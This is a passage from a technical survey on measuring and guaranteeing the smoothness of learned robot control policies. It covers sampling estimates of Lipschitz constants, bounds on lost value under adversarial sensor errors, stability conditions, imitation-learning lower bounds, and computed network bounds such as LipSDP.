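All these states are physically possible, but a trace contains only one successor of each state. To draw more, the tester has to reset a simulator to the previous state and rerun the step, and a physical robot can rarely be reset this way. Kwak and Hwang avoid the need for resets during training by adding a network output that predicts the average next action. The definition is also of no use when the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, because each state then has only one successor.

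### Searching for the worst neighbour

A gradient search looks for the neighbour whose action differs most from the action in the original state. Shen and colleagues run such a search during training. In general form, it works like this:

1. Displace the state by a small random amount.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared action difference with respect to the displaced state.
3. Take a short step in the direction of the gradient.
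4. If the new point lies outside the permitted neighbourhood, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The random displacement is necessary because the squared difference has its minimum, zero, at the original state, so its gradient there is also zero.

The search can still miss a large difference in action if it starts in the wrong place. For example, policy B, the pendulum controller, switches sharply at θ = 0, and a tester might search within 0.2 radians of θ = 0.1. A search that starts at 0.09 moves down through zero to −0.1, where the torque differs by 3.98 newton-metres. A search that starts at 0.11 moves up to 0.3 and finds a difference of only 0.01. Half of all small random displacements put the starting point above 0.1, so a tester should run the search several times from each state.

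### Nearest neighbours among recorded states

If there are enough traces, the tester can pair recorded states and doesn't need to construct any. The two states in each pair should come from different runs. Otherwise, the nearest neighbour of a state is often the state one step earlier or later, and the test measures temporal smoothness again.

Ahn and colleagues also used recorded states, but matched them by the states that came next. They had proved that penalizing action changes between successive steps also limits how much actions differ between states with the same next state, and they wanted to see this effect in practice. For each trained policy, they recorded 10,000 runs with random action noise, which gave 5.3 to 9.9 million transitions, and drew 20,000 of these as queries. For each query, they found the 4, 32 or 128 transitions from other runs whose next states were closest to the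 query's next state in scaled coordinates. They then took the states that preceded those next states and averaged the squared difference between the policy's mean actions over pairs of these states from different runs.

The tests covered Hopper and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC:

| Robot and algorithm | Temporal penalty | 4 neighbours | 32 neighbours | 128 neighbours |
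|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | no | 0.384 | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Hopper, PPO | yes | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Hopper, SAC | no | 0.172 | 0.194 | 0.214 |
| Hopper, SAC | yes | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Walker, PPO | no | 0.535 | 0.608 | 0.665 |
| Walker, PPO | yes | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Walker, SAC | no | 0.253 | 0.303 | 0.347 |
| Walker, SAC | yes | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

The penalty lowered the figure in every case, by a factor of 7 to 64, and the confidence intervals are far from overlapping. The square root of the figure is easier to judge because it gives the typical distance between two actions. On Hopper, which has three motors with commands between −1 and 1, that distance for PPO with 4 neighbours was 0.62 without the penalty and 0.08 with it.

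If a policy changes gradually from state to state, the figure should fall as the neighbourhood shrinks. For the Hopper controllers trained with PPO and the penalty, it halved when the number of neighbours was cut from 128 to 4. Without the penalty, it fell by only 9%, which suggests that those controllers act quite differently even in the most similar recorded states. But the neighbourhoods may not have shrunk much. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, and if the recorded states filled all 11 dimensions evenly, the 128th neighbour would be only about 1.4 times as far away as the 4th.

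Matching on the next state may miss some of the sharp switches in action that a smoothness test most needs to find. If the policy acts very differently in two nearly identical states, their next states tend to differ, so the procedure is less likely to pair them. States that lead to the same next state also need not be close to each other, because a robot can reach one position from several directions. For both reasons, the figures support Ahn and colleagues' claim about shared next states better than they measure spatial smoothness. The separate test with random sensor errors is more direct evidence of smoothness.

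### Estimates from disturbed actions

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) produce neighbouring states by perturbing the action. They wanted to know why generative robot policies, which refine random noise into an action over several steps, sometimes outperform regression policies, which output the action directly. One possible explanation was that generative policies can switch more sharply between actions as the observation changes. The researchers tested this by estimating Lipschitz constants.

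They chose 100 "critical states", where the human demonstrations were most ambiguous about what to do. At each one they added Gaussian noise to the demonstrated action, ran the simulator for one step and gave the resulting observation to the policy. They did this 64 times per state, each time dividing the change in the policy's action by the size of the noise. They kept the largest ratio at each state and averaged these maxima over the 100 states. The simulator can produce every observation used in the test. The method also works with camera images, where random changes to the pixels would mostly produce images that match no real scene.

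The table gives averages over three network architectures. Push-T involves pushing a T-shaped block to a target, Kitchen is a sequence of several household tasks, and Tool-Hang requires very precise placement.

| Task and input | Regression | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, state | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push-T, image | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen, state | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Tool-Hang, state | 1.71 | 1.41 |
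| Tool-Hang, image | 1.65 | 1.37 |

The generative policies were not more sensitive. For the tasks with state input, Pan and colleagues also report each architecture separately, and regression had the higher figure in all nine comparisons. But the spread is wide, and the ranges overlap in eight of the nine. With one architecture, for example, the Kitchen figures were 13.47 ± 2.80 for regression and 13.31 ± 4.13 for the generative policy. The results are good evidence against the proposed explanation, but weak evidence that regression policies are much more sensitive.

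These numbers are not Lipschitz constants in the usual sense, because the denominator is the size of the action noise, not the distance between observations. They combine the policy's sensitivity with the simulator's response to the disturbance. If noise of size 1 moves the next observation by 0.1, and the policy changes its action by 5 per unit change in observation, the estimate is 0.5 although the policy's sensitivity is 5. Kitchen's high figure could therefore come from the task as much as from the policies. Comparing two policies on the same task is safer, since both face the same disturbances.

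The published algorithm is also ambiguous. As written, it compares the policy's action after the disturbance with the demonstrator's action, rather than with the policy's own action after an undisturbed step. If the code does the same, the estimates include ordinary imitation error as well as sensitivity.

### A complete estimate

The following pseudocode combines these choices for a deterministic policy π. The reference traces set the scale, and "neighbour" stands for the tester's chosen sampling method.

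```
scale = standard deviation of each reading in the reference traces

for each trace i from 1 to N:
    repeat q times:
        s = random state from trace i
        repeat m times:
            n = neighbour(s)
            distance = length of (n - s) / scale
            if distance is not zero:
                change = length of π(n) - π(s)
                store i, distance, change, change / distance

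report the mean, 95th percentile and maximum of the ratios,
       the typical distance, and N, q and m
for error bars: redraw whole traces at random and recompute
```

The typical distance belongs in the report because the ratio can depend strongly on it. For policy B at the upright position, the ratio is almost 60 for a displacement of 0.001 radians but 20 for a displacement of 0.1 radians.

### Why the sampled maximum is only a lower bound

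Each ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so even the largest ratio in a sample can underestimate it, and the average is lower still. Kobayashi acknowledges this gap between the two, but replaced the largest ratio in each L2C2 box with the average because searching for the largest took too much computation. Kobayashi and Yamanaka later attributed part of L2C2's weak smoothing to this replacement, because training on an average does too little about the worst cases.

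A linear policy with one output shows how much random displacements can underestimate worst-case sensitivity. Let the action be w · s, where s is the state and w is a vector of n weights. A displacement of length 1 in direction v changes the action by |w · v|, which equals ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and v. The largest possible change is ‖w‖, when v points along w. When n is large, however, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to w. The average absolute cosine is approximately √(2/(πn)), or 0.08 for 100 inputs, so a random displacement changes the action by about 8% of the worst case on average.

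With a hundred inputs, taking more samples improves the estimate slowly. The best of 1,000 random directions reveals about a third of the worst case, and only about one direction in ten million reveals half or more. With three inputs, a single random direction reveals half of the worst case on average, and the best of 1,000 reveals 99.9%. A sampling method that works well on the pendulum can therefore fail badly on a robot with a hundred sensor readings.

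For this linear policy, one gradient calculation gives w and therefore the exact answer. For a neural network, the gradient is exact only at the tested states, and the policy may be steeper between them. A guaranteed upper bound on the steepness requires a calculation that covers a whole region of states at once.

Random sampling is a reasonable way to measure how the controller responds to random noise. Independent errors on 100 sensors rarely line up with w, so the low average correctly describes their typical effect. But that average is a poor guide to the effect of a systematic error, such as several sensors drifting together, that points in the sensitive direction.

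### How many traces

Successive states in a trace resemble each other, so a second measurement from the same trace adds less information than one from a new trace. If any two measurements from the same trace have correlation ρ, then q measurements from each of N traces are worth about

N · q / (1 + (q − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 200 states from each of 10 traces are worth about 49 independent measurements. Taking 20 states from each of 100 traces also gives 2,000 measurements, but they are worth about 417. In practice the correlation is higher for states close together in time, which is another reason to spread the samples out. Ahn and colleagues' 20,000 queries came from 10,000 runs, so they averaged only two per run.

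A small sample of runs, like a small sample of pairs, can miss rare jumps. If one run in a hundred contains a jump, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Ten runs without a jump don't rule out a controller that jumps in a quarter of its runs.

Traces from one controller, however many, describe only that controller, so comparing training methods requires repeating the training. In their main experiments, Ahn and colleagues trained ten controllers with each method, evaluated each controller from ten starting conditions not used in training, and computed confidence intervals across the ten training runs.

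### States the policy does not visit

When a policy is tested on states from its own traces, its behaviour determines which states are tested. A pendulum controller that swings the rod up in 50 steps and balances it for the remaining 150 spends three quarters of its trace near the top, so its mean sensitivity is mostly its sensitivity while balancing. If every run starts with the rod upright, the test never covers the swing-up and would miss an abrupt change of torque near the bottom. Adding noise extends the test only slightly beyond the visited states, and the L2C2 and ASAP neighbourhoods also stay close to them.

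Testing each controller only on the states it visits can distort comparisons. A walking controller that falls after one second is tested only on the first second of walking, while a better one is also tested on everything that comes later. One solution is to pool the states from all the controllers' traces and test each controller on the whole pool. Pan and colleagues also compare both kinds of policy on the same states, because they take the critical states from the demonstrations. But a pool contains states that a particular controller would never reach, and a sharp change in action there may be harmless. Results on the controller's own states describe normal operation, and results on the pooled states show what might happen if a disturbance pushed the system elsewhere, so both are worth reporting.

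Leaving the action noise on while recording, as Ahn and colleagues did for their nearest-neighbour test, also widens the range of states. However, the extra states come from random actions and may not resemble those that a gust of wind or a worn joint would cause.

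## What has been proved about smooth policies

How much a sensor error harms performance depends on the machine as well as the policy, so every useful theorem about smooth policies has to assume something about the machine. Theorems that assume very little give guarantees too weak to use, and stronger guarantees require a stable control loop.

### Decisions under false observations

A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a reward R, a discount factor γ and a rule p that gives the probability of each next state. Zhang and colleagues extend it to a *state-adversarial* decision process by adding an adversary ν and a perturbation set B(s) for each state s. Each step then works as follows:

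1. The system is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy draws an action from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The reward and the next state follow from that action and the true state s.

Write V(s) for the policy's expected return from state s with correct observations, and Ṽ(s) for its expected return under the most damaging adversary. If the policy is fixed, finding this adversary is itself an ordinary decision problem, in which the false observations are the actions and the rewards change sign. The worst-case value therefore satisfies

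Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)].

Starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to Ṽ. With a handful of states a computer can do this exactly.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving out of state 1 earns a reward of 1, as does staying in state 2 or 3, and everything else earns nothing. Without an adversary, the best policy earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. An adversary that can report any state reduces that value to 0. It reports state 2 when the true state is 1, so the policy stays, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, so the policy moves. A policy that chooses between the two actions at random with equal probability does better, because its actions don't depend on the reported state.

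| Policy | Worst case from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Each of the last three policies behaves the same way in every state, so all three are perfectly smooth and the adversary does not reduce their values. Their average values over the three states are 50, 67 and 33. Smoothness therefore preserves a policy's value under attack, whether that value is high or low.

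The example also has no policy that is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay there. If it moved on observing state 1, the adversary could report state 1 while the system was in state 2 and make it leave. So it must stay in state 1 too, where it earns nothing, while the coin toss earns 50. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of an optimal policy probably doesn't suit this setting. Their example is extreme, however, because a perturbation set that contains every state makes the observation uninformative, whereas an error of half a degree leaves most of the information intact.

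### A bound on the loss of value

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues prove a general bound, their Theorem 5:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

TV is the total variation between the two action distributions, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The bound holds for every environment with the same R_max.

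The proof treats the policy and the adversary together as a second policy, π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)). The problem is then to limit how much the values of two policies can differ. An inequality from earlier work by Achiam and colleagues splits this difference into two parts:

- The policies choose different actions in the same states and so collect different rewards. Zhang and colleagues bound this part by 2 · R_max · TV.
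- The different actions lead to different states later on. This part is at most 2 · R_max · TV · γ/(1 − γ)².

Adding the two gives α. The second part contains a square because errors accumulate in two ways. With γ = 0.99, roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps count towards the return. The adversary can cause a wrong action at any of them, and each wrong action can reduce all the rewards that follow.

The published proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first part, where the rewards can also differ at every step. Restoring it changes α to 2 · R_max/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, α rises from 19,802 to 20,000, which makes little practical difference.

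With either constant, the bound is very weak. Returns in this case lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. Under the published constant, a total variation of just 0.01 permits a loss of 198. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the total variation must stay below about 0.0005. For a Gaussian policy with fixed noise, this means a sensor error can shift the mean action by at most about 0.125% of the noise's standard deviation.

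A better proof could not improve the constant much. Imagine a robot that earns 1 for every step along a cliff edge, and −1 at every step from the moment it steps off. With correct observations it always walks forward, and its value is 100. Suppose the adversary can show it an observation that makes it step off with probability 0.01. The total variation is then 0.01, and the value falls to about −0.5, so the loss is 100.5, or half of the largest possible loss. As the probability shrinks, the ratio of loss to total variation approaches 20,000. On most machines a slightly wrong action does less harm than in this example, but a better guarantee would require assuming so.

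The bound is also useless for deterministic policies. Two different actions have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are, so a torque of 1.00 and a torque of 1.01 count as completely different. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating the deterministic action as the mean of a Gaussian.

### The version for Lipschitz policies

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, handle deterministic policies directly. (Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions.) They assume that the states form a bounded set, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that the environment itself changes gradually:

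- |R(s, a) − R(s′, a′)| ≤ L_r · (distance between the actions + distance between the states)
- TV(p(·|s, a), p(·|s′, a′)) ≤ L_P · (the same sum)

If the adversary can move the observation by at most a small ε, and the policy's Lipschitz constant is K, then the loss of value from any state is at most

α · K · ε, with α = (1/(1 − γ)) · [L_r + γ · L_P · R_max/(1 − γ)].

The false observation changes the action by at most Kε. This changes the immediate reward by at most L_r · Kε and the probabilities of the next state by at most L_P · Kε in total variation. The values of two states can differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ). The outer factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the adversary can falsify the observation at every step. For stochastic policies, Wu and colleagues measure K in total variation and obtain α = R_max/(1 − γ)². This is half of the corrected constant above because their rewards span a range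 of R_max instead of 2 · R_max.

Whether the result is informative depends mostly on L_P. Take γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, K = 1 and ε = 0.01. If L_r and L_P are both 1, α is 10,000 and the permitted loss is 100, which is the largest loss possible. If L_P is 0.01 and L_r is still 1, α falls to 199 and the permitted loss to about 2.

The condition on L_P excludes many systems for which engineers would want a guarantee. In a deterministic plant, each state and action lead to exactly one next state, and two different next states have a total variation of 1 however close they are. No finite L_P works, so the theorem does not cover the pendulum simulator or most other physics simulators. The theorem does cover plants with random disturbances, but its guarantee weakens as the plant becomes more predictable. If the disturbance is Gaussian and an action error shifts the next state by the same amount, L_P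 has to be at least about 0.4 divided by the disturbance's standard deviation, so it grows as the disturbance shrinks.

Wu and colleagues also point out that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant may still be robust, because the bound is conservative. They note that a strict limit on the constant can stop the policy from copying the expert accurately, and that this error adds to the loss the adversary causes.

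Measuring how far the next state moves, instead of the total variation, would remove the problem with deterministic plants. But one would then need to know whether a displaced state returns to where it should be or drifts further away.

### How an error grows around the loop

Suppose the plant moves from state x and action u to f(x, u), and f is Lipschitz with constant a for the state and b for the action. Let the policy have Lipschitz constant K, and let each observation be wrong by at most ε. Compare a run with sensor errors to a run without them from the same starting state, and write d_t for the distance between the two states at step t. The actions differ by at most K · (d_t + ε), so

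d_{t+1} ≤ a · d_t + b · K · (d_t + ε) = g · d_t + b · K · ε, where g = a + b · K.

The runs start together, so d₀ = 0. Applying the inequality t times gives

d_t ≤ b · K · ε · (1 + g + g² + … + g^(t−1)).

If g is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − g), and the runs stay within b · K · ε/(1 − g) of each other. If g is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

This argument needs only Lipschitz constants, but it can be far too pessimistic because it ignores the direction in which the controller pushes. It treats a controller that steers the state back towards its target the same as one that pushes it away. Lowering K always lowers g, but if a is 1 or more, no policy gets g below 1, so the formula cannot certify any controller for a plant that needs one to stay upright.

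### A plant with one number as its state

The gap between this bound and the actual error is easy to see on a plant whose state is a single number:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −k · (x + e) and |e| ≤ 0.01.

Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The controller pushes it back in proportion to the measured value, and k is both the strength of the push and the policy's Lipschitz constant. Substituting u gives

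x′ = (1.2 − k) · x − k · e.

The loop is stable when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. In that range, the largest error that can persist is

0.01 · k / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

The table also gives the root-mean-square error when the sensor errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01.

| k | Factor 1.2 − k | Worst steady error | Typical steady error |
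|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The smoothest policies, those with k below 0.2, all leave the loop unstable. At k = 0.1, a displacement of 0.01 grows to more than 1 within 50 steps even if the sensor is perfect. At k = 0.3 the loop is stable, but it removes only a tenth of the state's error at each step, so a constant sensor error builds up to three times its own size. At k = 2 the controller overshoots, and the worst sensor error is one that alternates in sign at every step. The smallest worst-case error, 0.012, occurs at k = 1.2, where each step cancels the previous state completely. For this controller, the Lipschitz argument above gives g = 2.4 and an error bound of about 54 after ten steps.

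The best k also depends on the kind of sensor error. Independent random errors partly cancel if the controller reacts gently, and the typical error is smallest when k is about 0.37. A smoothness penalty that lowered k from 1.2 to 0.3 would reduce the typical error by more than 40% but make the worst case two and a half times as large. The loop would also tolerate less change in the plant, becoming unstable if the growth factor rose from 1.2 to 1.3, whereas with k = 1.2 it remains stable up to a growth factor of 2.2.

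### Conditions that keep errors from growing

Control theorists describe the property that matters here as *incremental stability*, which means that the loop forgets small differences. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong form of it. Take two runs of the same system with different starting states and different inputs u and u′. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

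distance at step t + 1 ≤ C · ρᵗ · (starting distance) + Σ C · ρ^(t−j) · ‖u_j − u′_j‖, summed over j = 1 to t.

Every difference in the starting state or past inputs shrinks by a factor of ρ per step. The definition can apply to the plant alone or to the plant and policy together. In the second case, the inputs are disturbances added to the policy's action.

For plant and policy together, the definition gives a better bound on sensor errors. An observation error of at most ε changes the action of a K-Lipschitz policy by at most Kε, which acts like an added disturbance. Summing the series shows that sensor errors can never move the state by more than

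C · K · ε / (1 − ρ).

The scalar plant has C = 1 and ρ = |1.2 − k|, and the formula reproduces its worst-case errors exactly. Smoothness enters through K in the numerator, and stability through 1 − ρ in the denominator. Making a policy smoother lowers K but can also raise ρ, so the error given by the formula shrinks only if K falls by a larger factor than 1 − ρ. From k = 1.2 to k = 0.3, K falls by a factor of 4 while 1 − ρ falls by a factor of 10.

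Jin and Lavaei give a way to check stability before knowing the policy's weights. Their plant runs in continuous time, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and may have an additional nonlinear part that satisfies a known limit. Instead of a single Lipschitz constant, they set a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the policy Jacobian. A computer then searches for a matrix P, a set of non-negative weights and a finite number G that satisfy a certain matrix inequality. If it finds them, every policy within the limits satisfies

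∫ |x|² dt ≤ G² · ∫ |e|² dt,

where e is any disturbance added to the action and the system starts at rest. The proof uses xᵀPx as a kind of stored energy. The matrix inequality ensures that this energy can rise only as fast as the disturbance supplies it, whichever permitted policy is running. The guarantee therefore continues to hold while training changes the network, as long as its derivatives stay within the limits.

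Separate signed limits on the slope of each output with respect to each input keep information that a single Lipschitz constant leaves out. Jin and Lavaei illustrate this with a function of two inputs and two outputs whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first output depends only on the first input, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and its second output depends only on the second input. A certificate based on the constant alone would have to allow slopes from −1 to 1 between every input and every output. For linear plants, they also prove that their test is close to necessary, in the sense that if it fails, some policy in a slightly larger class makes the loop unstable.

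If the plant is unstable on its own, engineers must add a simple hand-designed controller before the certificate can apply, as Jin and Lavaei do in a simulated aircraft formation-flying task. For example, adding −0.7x to the scalar plant leaves x′ = 0.5x + u. A learned policy that outputs zero at x = 0 can then have any slope strictly between −1.5 and 0.5 without making the loop unstable. A single Lipschitz limit would have to be below 0.5, because it restricts the size of the slope but not its sign.

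### Imitating a smooth expert

Many robots learn from recorded demonstrations instead of trial and error. The recordings don't show what happens after the robot's own mistakes, so small errors may take it to states that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this problem can be severe even when the expert is smooth and the plant tolerates errors.

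Their learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot try anything out. The training error measures how far the learner's actions are from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. The execution error is the extra cost when the learner controls the plant itself. In the main theorem, the expert is deterministic, Lipschitz and smooth, and the plant is exponentially incrementally stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The learned policy has to be "simple", which means three things:

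- its mean action is Lipschitz with constant L and has second derivatives of at most M
- any randomness in its actions is the same in every state
- its action depends only on the current state, and not on time or history

For a suitable family of such problems, some simple policy can reach a training error of about ε_n, which shrinks as n grows. But for any method that produces simple policies, the family contains a problem in which the execution error is at least a constant times

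min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M · L²)}.

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If ε_n shrinks as 1/√n, offsetting an increase in the horizon from 100 to 200 steps would take roughly 17,000 times as many demonstrations. The second term caps the growth, and this cap is higher for smaller L and M, so the theorem guarantees larger failures for smoother policies.

The proof rests on two plants that look identical in the demonstrations. With numbers that match the factor 1.05, they are:

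| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ | −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ |
| Next x₂ | −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₂ | 0.6x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ | 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.3x₁ | 0 |

Both plants are stable without control. In plant 1, x₁ alone would grow by 20% per step, but its interaction with x₂ counteracts this growth. In this part of the problem, the demonstrations all start with x₁ = 0, and the expert keeps it there. The demonstrations therefore show u₁ = −0.3x₂ and u₂ = 0 for both plants, and contain no information about the right response to x₁.

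A learner that copies u₁ = −0.3x₂ cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁, which removes the interaction that kept plant 1 stable. If the learner responds to x₁ with slope m, x₁ is multiplied at each step by 1.2 + m in plant 1 and by −0.95 + m in plant 2. These factors always differ by 2.15, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Even the best compromise, m = −0.125, gives factors of 1.075 and −1.075. Applying no control at all is safe in both plants, but it does not imitate the expert.

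To push x₁ away from zero, Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of states in which the expert follows an unknown curved function. The learner can't reproduce this function exactly from a finite number of demonstrations, and its error there becomes the first displacement of x₁.

They also prove the following three lower bounds for less restricted policies. Each holds up to a constant factor and concerns the hardest problem in a constructed family.

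| Plant without control | Learned policy | Execution error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Simple | 1.05^H · ε_n, capped at 1/(M · L²) |
| Stable | Smooth mean, no memory, randomness may vary with the state | 1.05^H · ε_n, capped at ε_n raised to a power below 1 |
| Possibly unstable | Any, including discontinuous policies and policies with memory | 2^H · ε_n, capped at 1 |

The second result uses a stricter measure of cost that gives more weight to rare, large errors. The third needs a state with many dimensions, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps. None of them shows that a typical robot task behaves this way.

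The theorems also don't apply to a controller that practises on the plant or in an accurate simulator, as most controllers trained by reinforcement learning do, because practice would reveal which of the two plants it is controlling. A learner that knows the plant's equations can instead restrict itself to policies that keep the loop incrementally stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if such a policy is L-Lipschitz, its execution error is at most (2 + L) · C/(1 − ρ) times its training error, a bound that doesn't depend on H. The theorems still apply to methods that learn only from recorded data, even if those methods are also given the cost function.

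Another remedy is to collect demonstrations in which the expert's states are spread widely enough at every step. The execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning with smooth policies then grows only in proportion to H. This holds even if the plant is unstable on its own, provided the expert stabilises it. Adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording can produce such data, because the demonstrations then show how the expert corrects a displacement of x₁.

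The remaining remedy is to stop requiring the policy to be smooth, deterministic and memoryless all at once. For the plant x′ = ±1.2x + u with an unknown sign, any policy that meets all three conditions fails for one of the two signs. A policy with memory can alternate between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x, which brings the state to exactly zero within two steps because one of the two actions must be right. The wrong action multiplies the size of the state by 2.4, but it is applied at most once. Choosing between the two at random at each step also works with high probability, and so does a discontinuous rule that chooses according to the size of x.

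In simulations of their difficult stable plant, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, a common kind of generative policy, did better. Executing its actions in uninterrupted chunks of four or eight improved it further, because the plant is stable without feedback. For the same reason, purely random actions did better than every learned policy. They present these results as preliminary evidence that more complex policies can avoid the problem.

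## Computed bounds and networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

The guarantees for smooth policies hold only if the value used for the policy's Lipschitz constant K is at least as large as the true constant. Sampling can't confirm this because it finds only lower bounds on K. An engineer can instead compute an upper bound for a trained network, or choose a network design whose constant can't exceed a set limit.

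### The product of the layer norms

A typical policy network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant vector. An activation function then changes each of the resulting numbers separately. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A linear layer increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the operator norm of W. ReLU never increases the distance, because its slope is either 0 or 1. A network with N layers therefore satisfies

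K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

This bound is quick to compute but can be far too high. Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs, where W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10). The first layer multiplies the first input by 10 and the second layer multiplies the result by 0.1, so the first output is ReLU(x₁). The second output is ReLU(x₂) for the same reason. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but both matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. The bound would be exact only if both layers stretched the same input change by their maximum factor, and no input change does this here. Chaining three copies of this network raises the bound to a million, while the true constant remains 1.

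### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

At any input, each ReLU neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. As long as no neuron switches, the network is linear and its Jacobian is constant. The exact Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over the on/off patterns that occur for some input. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, and it can be hard to tell which occur.

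For example, the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first neuron is on only when x is positive, and the second only when x is negative. A calculation that allows both to be on at once gives a slope of 2.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) cites Virmaux and Scaman (2018) for the result that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. No known method can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, so practical methods compute an upper bound instead. Dividing the best sampled lower bound by this upper bound gives a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tight the upper bound is.

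### Semidefinite programming

The LipSDP method computes much tighter bounds by analysing all the layers together. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) describe it and several faster versions in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*.

Compare two inputs that differ by δx. Between them, the number entering some neuron changes by δz and the number leaving it by δh. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1, δh lies between 0 and δz, and therefore

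δh · (δz − δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP assigns a non-negative weight λ to each neuron. It then looks for weights, and for the smallest possible number M, such that

M² · ‖δx‖² − ‖δy‖² − 2 Σ λ · δh · (δz − δh) ≥ 0

for all values of δx and δh, where δy is the change in the network's output. In a real network the sum is never negative, so the condition implies ‖δy‖ ≤ M · ‖δx‖, and M is an upper bound on K. The left side is a quadratic expression, so the condition is equivalent to a certain matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming is the standard way to optimise under conditions of this kind.

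For the network with diagonal weights, LipSDP gives the exact Lipschitz constant. The first neuron has δz = 10 · δx₁ and adds 0.1 · δh₁ to the output. With M = 1 and λ = 0.01, its share of the left side is (δx₁ − 0.1 · δh₁)². With λ = 100, the second neuron's share is (δx₂ − 10 · δh₂)². Squares are never negative, so the constant is at most 1. If both neurons had to use the same λ, the best bound would be about 50.

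LipSDP isn't always exact. It gives a bound of 2 for the function g because it doesn't use the fact that the two neurons are never active at the same time.

The matrix also grows with the number of neurons, so a deep network can exhaust the computer's memory. One faster version, ECLipsE, solves a small problem for each layer in turn. ECLipsE-Fast replaces these problems with a formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same weight, which usually makes the bound looser.

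### Bounds for one region

A global bound can be unhelpful even when it is exact. The pendulum policy B, with torque −2 tanh(30θ), has a global constant of 60 because it switches sharply at θ = 0, but it is almost flat elsewhere. Propagating intervals through the network gives a bound for one region at a time. If θ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, the input of the tanh lies between 3 and 6, where its slope is at most 0.0099. The torque's slope is therefore at most 60 × 0.0099, or about 0.6, at every angle in the interval, including untested ones. For the function g, an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 shows that the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the slope is exactly 1.

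Intervals become loose in deeper networks because they don't record how numbers depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always zero. *Linear relaxation* avoids much of this looseness by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line can be 0.75 · (z + 1) and the lower line can be 0. The method then writes the bounds on later layers as linear functions of the network's input, so terms such as x and −x can cancel.

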